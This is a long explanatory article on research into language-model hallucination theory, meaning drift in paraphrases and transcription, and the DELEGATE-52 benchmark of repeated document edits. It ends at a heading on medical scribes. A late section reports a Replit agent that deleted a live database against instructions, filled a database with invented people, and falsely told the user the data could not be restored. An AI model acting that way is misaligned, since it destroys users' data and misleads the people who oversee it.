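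Most of this work builds on a game introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as sentences, programs or numbers. An opponent secretly picks one language from a collection that both sides know, then reveals its strings one at a time, in an order that eventually includes every one. After each string, the player must name another in the language that the opponent hasn't revealed. The player achieves "generation in the limit" if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if it never knows that it has stopped.

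For example, the collection might contain the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number, the set with only that number missing. The opponent reveals 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The player cannot tell whether 4 is missing from the language or hasn't come up yet, and the opponent can keep the player unsure about some number forever. The player can still generate well by always naming the smallest number that neither side has named. If 4 is missing, naming it is the player's only mistake, and the player moves on to 6.

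Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a player can succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. The player can generate valid strings without ever learning exactly which strings are valid. The result was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that identifying the opponent's language is impossible for most collections of interest.

Their method, however, can lose breadth. The player keeps a series of candidate languages, each inside the one before and all consistent with the examples so far, and generates from smaller and smaller ones. Once the candidate lies entirely within the true language, every string from it is valid. But the player never knows whether it has reached that point, so it keeps moving to smaller candidates, and its output can shrink to a vanishing share of the true language. As *Exploring Facets of Language Generation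 in the Limit* (2024) notes, Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this trade-off was unavoidable.

### Full coverage and partial coverage

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the trade-off is unavoidable under a strict definition of breadth, which requires that a generator eventually be able to output every valid string it hasn't seen and nothing else. For most collections of interest, this is impossible for a large class of generators, including any that write one token at a time, as language models do. The result holds whether an opponent chooses the examples or they are drawn at random.

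The collection with one missing number shows why. Suppose the opponent withholds 4 while revealing other numbers. If the player always keeps 4 among its possible outputs, the opponent never reveals it, and the player remains able to hallucinate. If the player rules 4 out, the opponent reveals it and starts withholding a later number. By repeating this forever, the opponent reveals every number, and the player keeps ruling out valid ones.

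A generator whose range of output eventually settles still fails even if it may leave out a finite number of valid strings. Examples of invalid strings solve the problem. Telling the player that 4 does not belong identifies the language, and the same kind of feedback makes full breadth possible for every countable collection. The paper presents this as a theoretical reason to train models on feedback about their errors as well as on correct text.

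Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked how much of a language a player can cover if it doesn't need to cover everything. They list the valid strings in a fixed order and calculate what share of the first N the player ever names. The lower density is the level this share does not fall below as N grows large.

Kleinberg and Wei first found a method whose mistakes eventually stop and whose lower density is at least 1/8 for every countable collection. Their follow-up, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), raised this to 1/2 and showed that no method can guarantee more, because the player may not name strings that the opponent has already revealed, and the opponent can always reveal about half of them first. In the number game, a player reaches 1/2 by always naming the smallest available number.

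The limit of 1/2 applies even to a player who knows the language from the start, so having to learn which strings are valid and eventually stop making mistakes does not lower the breadth a player can guarantee on this measure. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, confirm that the limit comes from the ban on repetition. If the player may repeat known strings in even a small fixed share of its turns, it can cover the whole language and still stop making mistakes.

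### Allowing errors to continue forever

Language models keep making mistakes, so Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, limited how often errors may occur instead of requiring them to stop. They proved that for some collections, a player can succeed only if it never stops making errors.

One such collection is built from routes through an endless series of forks. The first stop on a route has one string, the second has two, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one route. Once the opponent reveals a string from a stop, the player can safely name the others there. When the opponent reveals the last of them, the player has to guess which way the route goes next, and the opponent can always choose the other way. The player therefore makes one mistake per stop. After 100 stops, it has made 100 mistakes in 5,050 turns, or about 2%.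 After 1,000 stops, the rate is about 0.2%. The rate keeps falling towards zero, although the player never stops making mistakes.

In other collections, allowing errors at any rate doesn't increase breadth. Suppose each language contains every power of two, starting from 2, plus any selection of other numbers. A player can name powers of two forever without a mistake, but only 19 of the first million whole numbers are powers of two, so they make up a vanishing share of a language that contains many other numbers. Guessing those other numbers doesn't help, because the opponent can leave out every number the player guesses.

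More generally, Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that for any error rate above zero and any breadth from zero to 1/2, there is a collection for which a player can achieve exactly that combination. For that collection, the player cannot lower the error rate by giving up breadth, or increase breadth by accepting more errors.

All these difficult collections are uncountable, meaning they contain too many languages to put in a numbered list. The results therefore don't conflict with Kleinberg and Wei's guarantee of 1/2 for every countable collection. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether more errors bring more breadth for some collections.

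Errors increase breadth more clearly in a version of the game studied by Strauss and colleagues, in which the opponent permanently withholds much of the language. If the opponent reveals a steady 10% of it, a player who must eventually stop making mistakes can guarantee a density of only 5%, while a player who may keep making them at a rate that falls to zero can guarantee 90%.

One simple strategy achieves this. On most turns, the player uses its safe method to choose a string. On turns 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it names the next string from a list of all possible strings, whether valid or not. The player makes only 19 of these guesses in the first million turns, so its error rate tends to zero. Given unlimited time, it still names every string the opponent withheld.

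| | Collections | Definition of breadth | Errors allowed | Breadth achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Most countable collections of interest | The possible outputs at a given time are exactly the unseen valid strings | None in the limit | Full breadth is impossible |
| Kleinberg and Wei | Every countable collection | Share of the language that the player ever names | Finitely many | 1/2 |
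| Panigrahi and colleagues, powers of two | One uncountable collection | Share of the language that the player ever names | Any rate | 0 |
| Strauss and colleagues, with 10% revealed | Every countable collection | Share of the language that the player ever names | A rate that falls to zero | 90% |

The first two results can both be true of the same collection. In the one with a missing number, for example, the player names half of the language with at most one mistake but can never settle on a range of possible outputs that exactly matches the unseen valid numbers.

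### How far the theorems apply to real models

These theorems describe what happens over unlimited time and don't bound when the last mistake occurs. They also count a string as covered if the player ever names it. A million outputs from the strategy with 90% coverage would include at most 19 of the adventurous guesses. Density doesn't measure the kind of breadth needed by a writer who wants five different story ideas this afternoon.

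The uncountable collections may matter little in practice. Computer programs can be numbered, so all the languages whose valid strings a program could recognise form one countable collection. The hard cases from Panigrahi and colleagues must therefore include languages that no program can recognise. The impossibility result from Kalavasis and colleagues is closer to practice because it covers generators that write token by token, but few users need a model that could produce every valid sentence.

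A valid sentence in these games also need not be true, since the language could be the set of acceptable short stories. The basic game omits the prompt, which a real model uses to determine whether the user wants fiction or fact.

A theorem in *Innovation* seems to support the idea of a single property much more directly. The paper uses the framework behind Kalai and Vempala's statistical lower bound on errors, and defines innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. The theorem states that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, and that a model that never innovates cannot hallucinate.

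This depends on the framework's assumptions that true statements are rare and that a model cannot tell true statements it hasn't seen from false ones. The framework also defines facts by their source, so for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, anything Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination, even a correct new proof.

The assumptions suit arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but not the number game, where at most one number is missing and almost any new answer is right. They also don't suit subjects with rules that a model can learn, such as arithmetic and programming, where it can produce something new without guessing blindly.

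## Paraphrasing: changes of meaning in reworded text

Unlike a story idea, a paraphrase has an original it can contradict, so it can contain faithfulness errors. Rewording is among the most common uses of language models, and a single rewrite can make a text easier to read but also change its meaning.

### What readers and writers gain

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested whether simplified texts help people understand unfamiliar subjects. The researchers, all at Google, recruited 4,563 people and gave them passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, either in the original wording or simplified by the company's Gemini model. Readers of the original answered 44.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for readers of the simplified version. For biomedical papers,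 the gain was 14.6 percentage points.

The rewording was unusually careful. During development, a second model split each original into claims, checked the rewrite for each one, and penalised anything lost, added or distorted. The team's software revised the instructions 824 times to improve the scores. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and asks for a simpler version has none of these checks. The test also had only two questions per passage, so it could easily miss a lost "possibly".

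People writing in a second language may benefit too. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) cites Lin and Zhu, who found significantly more model-assisted writing among non-native English speakers than among native speakers. In an experiment in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (2025), non-native speakers corrected machine translations while talking to a partner. When the software also offered a model's paraphrases, they started more distinct exchanges of information, but their measured agency did not increase.

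### Essays that lose their position

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write less than 40% of their text, if any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

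GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 34 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as unaided writers were with theirs.

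The researchers randomised access to the model, but not how much people used it. People with no strong opinion about money might be more likely both to let the model do the writing and to end up with a neutral essay. Lighter users' essays resembled the unaided ones, which is consistent with heavy use making essays neutral, but also with people who had weaker opinions using the model more.

A second test avoids this problem by starting from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

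They measured changes in meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers like those Doshi and Hauser used to compare stories. They reduced each list to two coordinates and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards an area that contained none of the human essays. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60% in general revisions, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%.

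Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so a long arrow doesn't prove that an essay's argument changed. The individual edits are more direct evidence. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, dropped "perhaps" and made the argument contradict itself.

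The paper's abstract reports that models significantly changed the meaning even when asked for grammar edits only. But the prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar," did not forbid other changes, and in the main test it came with an expert's comments, which also covered claims, evidence and reasoning. On one embedding model, grammar edits with those comments shifted the essays by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.012 and 0.013 without the comments. The "minimal" edits test restraint even less, because their prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. So grammar edits can change an argument, but the experiment doesn't establish how often ordinary proofreading does.

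### From "may" to "is"

Dropping a word like "perhaps" can matter a great deal in medicine or science. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "certainty distortion" for rewrites that should preserve the meaning but express more or less confidence than the original.

The researchers used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained uncertain language. Five models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the reworded version sounded more certain, without being told which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as unchanged if it picked a different version each time.

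| Share of rewrites that changed the certainty | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

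Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific findings. Llama also lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray sentences. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, well below Haiku's rate, but GPT-5.4 was no better than its smallest version. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

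The rates include slight differences in certainty. If only clear differences count, between 4.3% and 15.6% of the news rewrites changed in certainty, and four of the five models still raised it more often than they lowered it. The judge also makes mistakes, and in an early check it found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain. People find the task hard too. The 129 annotators agreed only weakly with one another, and the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical annotator did.

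One X-ray report contained the sentence "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). Over repeated paraphrases, "could be" became "may be present" and then "are present". The first change is slight, since "could" and "may" both leave the question open, but the second turns a possibility into a finding. In another sequence, "could represent" became "suggested by" and then "evidenced by". Every version used a normal phrase for reporting a scan, but each expressed more certainty than the one before.

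To measure this drift, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, which gave the models more to remove. (Errors can also build up when a model repeatedly edits structured files, which the DELEGATE-52 experiment tested.)

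Shortening a sentence often removes its hedges, but that explains only part of the increase in certainty. Several models also raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the original length.

Telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same degree of certainty reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases, and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so a publisher that checked only the average certainty of its articles might miss that about 40% of sentences were still distorted. Developers can also train a model to use only the claims it receives.

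### Correcting a page while transcribing it

A transcription should not reword the original. Organisations increasingly transcribe scanned documents with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models copy a page exactly or correct it, for example by changing "prbolem" to "problem".

They made 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters. In some English versions they scrambled the letters inside a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". In others they replaced letters with similar-looking or random ones. All the altered text was clearly legible, so a faithful transcript would reproduce every alteration.

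Two of the 15 systems tested were conventional programs for optical character recognition (OCR), which identify characters with little or no help from a language model. On English pages, the alterations added at most 0.72 percentage points to these programs' word error rates. The alterations added up to 6.9 points for general vision-language models, although Gemini 3 Flash did as well as the conventional programs.

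Some of these errors were silent corrections. When olmOCR-2, a model specialised in reading documents, got a scrambled English word wrong, it restored the original spelling 58.6% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash and the conventional programs, the figure was zero. These percentages are shares of the errors, as the paper's error rates show, although its text describes them as shares of all altered words. olmOCR-2 misread 4.8% of scrambled words, so it corrected about 2.8% of all scrambled words, or roughly one on a page with 44. By the same calculation, InternVL3.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 5%.

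Even a correction rate this low can matter if the misspelled word is a name in a contract or evidence of who wrote a letter. The alterations also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of words on clean pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages where other words were scrambled.

Lee and colleagues then highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original spelling of 4.9% of scrambled words and 6% of words with lookalike letters. It never restored scrambled words of eight or more letters, or words made of random letters, which left no familiar word to guess. In several layers, the altered word influenced the model's processing more than the correct one did, so the model had apparently detected the change. It restored the original mostly when its internal representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the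 correct one.

Explicitly instructing models to transcribe everything exactly, without corrections, helped but did not solve the problem. In two models, the instruction cut the number of errors caused by the alterations by roughly 30–50%. With it, scrambling added 1.07 percentage points to Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate instead of 2.04. But the instruction also raised that model's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%, so its total error rate on scrambled pages fell by only about a quarter.

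### Why a paraphrase is hard to check

In one of the rewrites from the certainty study, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size." The new sentence may well be true, but it omits that the radiologist was describing how the heart's outline appeared and placed it at the upper end of the normal range. Checking the spelling or confirming that the heart is a normal size would not reveal these omissions; only a comparison with the original would.

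The people who most need a paraphrase are often the least able to check it against the original. A patient asks for a simpler report because the original is too technical, and the reader of a news story rarely opens the scientific paper. Software that marks differences between two versions works well for a light edit, but in a full paraphrase it marks almost every word, so a reader can easily miss a change from "may" to "is" among dozens of harmless changes.

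Automatic measures of similarity can miss the same changes. Belem and colleagues found that embeddings of the rewrites stayed close to those of the originals even when the certainty had shifted. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 model versions. These rewrites also stayed close to the originals in overall meaning, but some numbers and capitalised terms disappeared. A simple program can list missing numbers, but noticing that a rewrite has lost some of the original's uncertainty takes a careful reader or another model, which makes errors of its own.

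Models also tend to replace odd phrases with more usual ones, and readers are less likely to notice these changes because the new wording reads smoothly. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* suggests that models steer the writing of non-native speakers towards American English norms, because their training text contains so much American English. A learner who wants to sound fluent may welcome this, but it may remove meaning that a witness or a novelist conveyed through unusual wording.

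Nobody has established why models strengthen claims. Belem and colleagues tested whether a model's own view of a scientific claim predicted how it changed the wording, and found no meaningful relationship. They suggest that models may have learned the conventions of certain genres, such as the confident tone of science news, or that post-training may reward answers that sound decisive. In either case, the habits that make a rewrite read well could also change its meaning. Such habits don't always alter the text, however, since Gemini 3 Flash read clean pages accurately and still left the misspellings uncorrected.

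### Comparison with human editors

People also change meaning when they reword text. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues suggests that around 30% of scientific findings become exaggerated as they pass through the media. The available comparisons only partly show whether models do worse than people at the same task.

Belem and colleagues' judge detected changed certainty in 23.9% of journalists' versions of the same scientific findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. But the journalists had their own editorial aims and may have had more information than the single sentence each model received. The researchers had also kept only findings whose news version closely matched the original, which probably removed the journalists' worst distortions. They call the comparison a rough check.

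The essay experiment has a closer human baseline, because students and models revised the same drafts with the same comments. But the students had written the drafts and could change their minds about self-driving cars, so their revisions show how much writers change their own arguments rather than how faithfully an editor preserves someone else's.

*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compares how human editors and six open models revised the same translations, written by other people, from English into 54 languages. The human editors changed 42.8% of the passages on average. The models were more likely to rewrite idiomatic translations and leave literal ones alone, the reverse of what the human editors did. On an automatic quality measure, the largest Gemma 4 model slightly improved on the first drafts, but most of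 the other models made them worse. The study measured quality and how literal the translations were, but did not count changes of meaning.

None of these studies compared how often professional editors and models changed the meaning of the same text when told to preserve it. Even if the two were equally faithful, their working methods would differ. A copy editor who is unsure what a sentence means can ask the author, and normally marks changes for approval, whereas a chatbot usually returns an unmarked new version and the author has to find the changes.

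## Long editing jobs: the DELEGATE-52 experiment

People can compare a reworded paragraph with the original, but they also give models whole files, such as accounts or calendars, for one edit after another, and often lack the time or knowledge to check each result. Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville call this "delegated work" in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). They tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. After 20 edits, even the three best models had lost an average of 25 points out of 100 on a measure of how much of the original document survived.

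### Making an edit and undoing it

Scoring edits automatically usually requires someone to prepare a correct version for every task. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse, and the paper calls each pair a round trip. A model makes the edit, then a new session of the same model receives the result with instructions for the inverse edit. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference in content is an error.

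One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one round trip, the model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order. If a $40 payment comes back as $400 or is missing, the model made a mistake in splitting or merging. The ledger has ten such tasks, including converting the amounts to euros and rewriting the file in the format of Beancount, an accounting program.

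The main experiment chains ten round trips, for 20 edits in all. Each trip starts from the files the previous one produced, so a payment that disappears in the second trip is still missing in the tenth. The model has no memory of earlier sessions. It receives the full text of the files and writes out the modified versions. Most documents have fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks repeat in a different order.

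The experiment has 310 of these work environments, about six per field. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, its editing tasks and a few related files that the tasks don't require. Hack Club's ledger, for example, comes with a chart of accounts, the organisation's expense policy and three other documents.

The researchers wrote a program for each field to compare the final document with the original. Each program extracts the content and ignores harmless differences in form. For a recipe, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

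The researchers required that deleting a given share of a document lower its score by at least that share, but the score could fall by more. A loss of 25 points therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the entries are wrong, and the paper's summary that the best models "corrupt an average of 25% of document content" is too literal.

A model could get a perfect score by returning every file unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% they had attempted only part, which probably made the edit easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

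### Scores after 20 edits

| Average score out of 100 | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| Average of all 19 models | 82.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

A short test would have missed some large differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

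Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python programming was the only field where most models passed, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in only 11 of the 52 fields. In about 80% of combinations of model and field, the final score was 80 or lower.

Models generally did better on repetitive documents full of numbers and symbols than on ordinary prose. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT 5.2, tasks that involved splitting and merging files or classifying their contents scored lower on average, although the correlations were weak. Splitting Hack Club's ledger by expense category requires both kinds of work.

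### Why the damage slows down

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of its score in the first round trip. If it had kept the same share in each of the next nine, it would have finished at about 72 (100 × 0.968^10), but it finished at 80.9. The gap is larger for GPT 5.4, which would have fallen to about 56 but finished at 71.5.

One reason is that some documents are much harder than others. Suppose a model never damages three quarters of its documents, but each round trip removes 12.8% of the remaining score on the rest. Its average after one trip would be 96.8, the same as Gemini's. After ten trips the hard documents would score about 25, but the average would still be 81 because the other three quarters would be intact. Other mixtures would fit too, so this example doesn't show how Gemini's errors were distributed.

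The pattern of large failures also suggests that the errors cluster. The researchers counted a critical failure whenever the score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip. Gemini had one in 6.5% of its first trips. If every later trip had carried the same independent risk, 49% of the runs would have included a critical failure by the end, but only 38% did. Once the most vulnerable documents have failed, the remaining ones are less likely to fail.

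These large failures account for more than 80% of the total loss in every model. A typical ledger may therefore come through several edits almost intact and then lose a large part of its content in the next one, rather than losing a little accuracy each time. A user who finds no errors in the first few results can't assume that later ones will be accurate.

Repeating tasks also slows the decline. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated a single task ten times, compared with 66.9 when the tasks varied. But repetition can't fully explain the slowdown, because in the main experiment GPT 5.4's loss per trip shrank from 5.7% in the first to 4.0% in the fourth, before any document had run out of new tasks.

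When the researchers extended the chain from 20 edits to 100, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, reaching 58.7 with no sign of levelling off.

### Missing entries and altered entries

A damaged ledger may be missing entries or have wrong details in the entries that remain. To separate deletion from corruption, Laban and colleagues counted the entries, ingredients or similar elements in each document before and after a round trip. They attributed any drop in the count to deletion and the rest of the lost score to corruption. If 95 of 100 ledger entries remain and the score is 80, deletion accounts for 5 points and corruption for 15.

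Deletion caused 70–73% of the damage by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The stronger models did less damage overall, but most of it was to content that remained in the document.

This method can't detect every deletion. If a model drops five payments and invents five others, the count stays the same and the whole loss appears as corruption. The researchers could apply the method in only 38 of the 52 fields. When they instead labelled individual failures by type, the models differed less. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o.

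The researchers' categories of corruption include hallucinated content, arithmetic mistakes, duplicated entries, changes of order and edits that the model failed to reverse. The deletion and corruption figures therefore don't measure how often the models made things up. A wrong euro amount caused by bad arithmetic is still a faithfulness error, and it misleads the treasurer as much as an invented one.

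Altered content is usually harder to notice than missing content. A changed amount in a ledger looks normal, but it's obvious when the ledger comes back half as long. A treasurer who has kept the original can compare the number of entries and the total, which should catch most lost payments and wrong amounts. These checks won't catch a payment filed under the wrong category, or two errors that cancel out.

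Asking another model to compare the files is unreliable. The researchers had GPT 5.4 rate how closely damaged documents matched their originals in meaning. Among pairs of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised programs' scores. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals. Embeddings had the same problem, and also missed changes of certainty in paraphrases.

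### Tools, longer files and irrelevant documents

In the main experiment, a model that had to change ten entries rewrote the entire ledger and could damage the other entries in the process. A program that edits only those ten lines would avoid this. So Laban and colleagues also ran four GPT models as agents, which can take several steps on their own and use tools. Their harness, the software that runs an agent and supplies its tools, let the models read, write and delete files and run Python code.

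All four models did worse with tools, by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4. One reason is that the models often didn't edit by running code, which would have helped. GPT 4.1 made only 10% of its edits this way, and GPT 5.4 made 45%. They made most of the other edits by writing the files out themselves, as they had without tools. With tools, the models also had to process two to five times as much input, which can make them less accurate.

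Unfamiliar tools might be another reason. The blog post *better models worse tools* argues that training can adapt a model so closely to one company's editing tool that it struggles with another tool for the same job. The post discusses Anthropic's Claude Code rather than the GPT models in this experiment, so it offers only a possible explanation.

Longer documents degraded more, and the difference grew with each edit. The researchers tested GPT 5.4 on documents from five fields, including accounting, in versions of about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. After two edits, the shortest versions scored 97.3 and the longest 90.1. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9.

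Irrelevant files had a similar effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score only from 94.3 to 94.7 after two edits, but from 71.5 to 77.8 after 20. Someone editing a ledger may therefore benefit from leaving the expense policy out of the prompt.

### What the experiment leaves out

The inverse edits make scoring possible, but they add work that ordinary users would rarely request, such as converting accounts to euros and back ten times. If both halves of a round trip do equal damage, Gemini 3.1 Pro loses about 1.6% of its score per edit and GPT 5.4 about 2.9%. The experiment can't test that assumption because it scores only the completed round trip.

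The instructions also don't tell the model that the edit will later be reversed, so it might reasonably discard a detail that the inverse edit needs but the new version doesn't. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the model to preserve the necessary information, for example by recording the original order when splitting a file. They also tested the tasks with two models, inspected the tasks with low scores, and rewrote or removed faulty instructions. Most of the preparation was semi-automated, so some flawed tasks may remain.

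Nobody reviewed the documents between edits. A treasurer who noticed a missing payment after the third edit would restore it, and the error would not carry into later edits. On the other hand, the documents were short and each instruction was complete. People often give vague instructions and correct them later, and the researchers expect this would make the results worse.

Microsoft's researchers published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* after the paper had attracted attention. The note describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test rather than a measure of how useful models are at work. It puts the losses of strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 edits, and the average loss in Python at less than 1%. It also emphasises that the harness was simple. According to Microsoft, commercial systems can reduce the damage with better tools, automatic checks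 and human oversight. That is plausible, but the note does not measure how much these help.

### Newer models and more careful editing

All the models in the experiment have successors. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which came 16 months later, so the best models of late 2026 may well score much higher than 80.9. Later benchmarks can't show how much higher, because they use different documents and scoring methods.

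Two later papers suggest that preserving a file remained difficult. *DocOps* (2026), published in July, tested agents with several combinations of model and harness. They did substantially worse when tasks required them to track more steps and preserve more of a file's structure. In November, *WordEval* (2026) reported that many of the eight agent systems it tested struggled even with single edits in Microsoft Word, and that the strongest did worse when it had to combine several edits. WordEval used artificial documents, so its scores don't predict how often an agent would damage an ordinary report.

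A benchmark can measure unwanted changes without inverse edits. *WordInferBench* (2026) compares each edited Word document with a correct version prepared in advance. It scores the requested change separately from the content the agent should have left alone, and a single difference in the parts of that content it checks is enough to fail. Such strict checks can be wrong. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which describes a similar test for office files, found that its software had rejected a correct value because the reference contained a rounded one. *WordInferBench* doesn't report this problem.

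*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined code repairs that passed the tests but also changed parts that weren't broken. Telling open models to preserve the rest of the code reduced these changes and made more of the repairs correct. Code can work as intended and still contain changes nobody requested, which qualifies the good Python results in DELEGATE-52.

*PatchWrite* (2026) has the model propose a change to a few lines of a scientific paper instead of rewriting a whole section. The software accepts the change only if the document still compiles into a PDF and the evidence it cites passes a check. Readers preferred the limited edit in all 16 comparisons where the facts had to stay the same.

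The system initially abandoned a quarter of its 192 edits because of a gap in the instructions. With the gap closed, it abandoned none, but the share of accepted edits that fully fixed the original fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%. Protecting the rest of a document doesn't guarantee that the requested edit is correct. The experiment also used only short articles and a single model to write the edits.

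A job like splitting a ledger requires the model to move every entry, so the software can't limit it to a few lines, but it can check the whole result. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a cycle in which a system makes a change, reads the result back by a separate route, compares it with the instruction and corrects any difference. For Hack Club's ledger, an ordinary program could match every payment in the new files to the original and report any that were missing, duplicated or different. The separate route matters because a model that has misread an amount may repeat the mistake when it checks its own work.

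### A deleted database and invented people

DELEGATE-52 used copies of documents, so its errors harmed nobody. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, described on X his experience of building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 business executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. He also reported that it had filled a database with records of about 4,000 people who didn't exist.

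Lemkin discovered the deletion quickly. The invented people were harder to notice, because an application full of plausible records can appear to work. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the deleted data, but the restoration worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can generate a convincing account of its own behaviour as easily as a convincing customer record. Lemkin's posts are one user's account and can't show how often such failures happen. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an unfinished application could no longer reach its customers' data.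 This protects the live records even if the agent ignores an instruction, but it doesn't stop the agent from inventing people in the test database.

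## Medical notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note, which the clinician should check before it enters the patient's record. About 40% of GPs (family doctors) in the UK say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh. Checking a note against the original conversation means replaying the recording, which few doctors have time to do.

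### What scribes save

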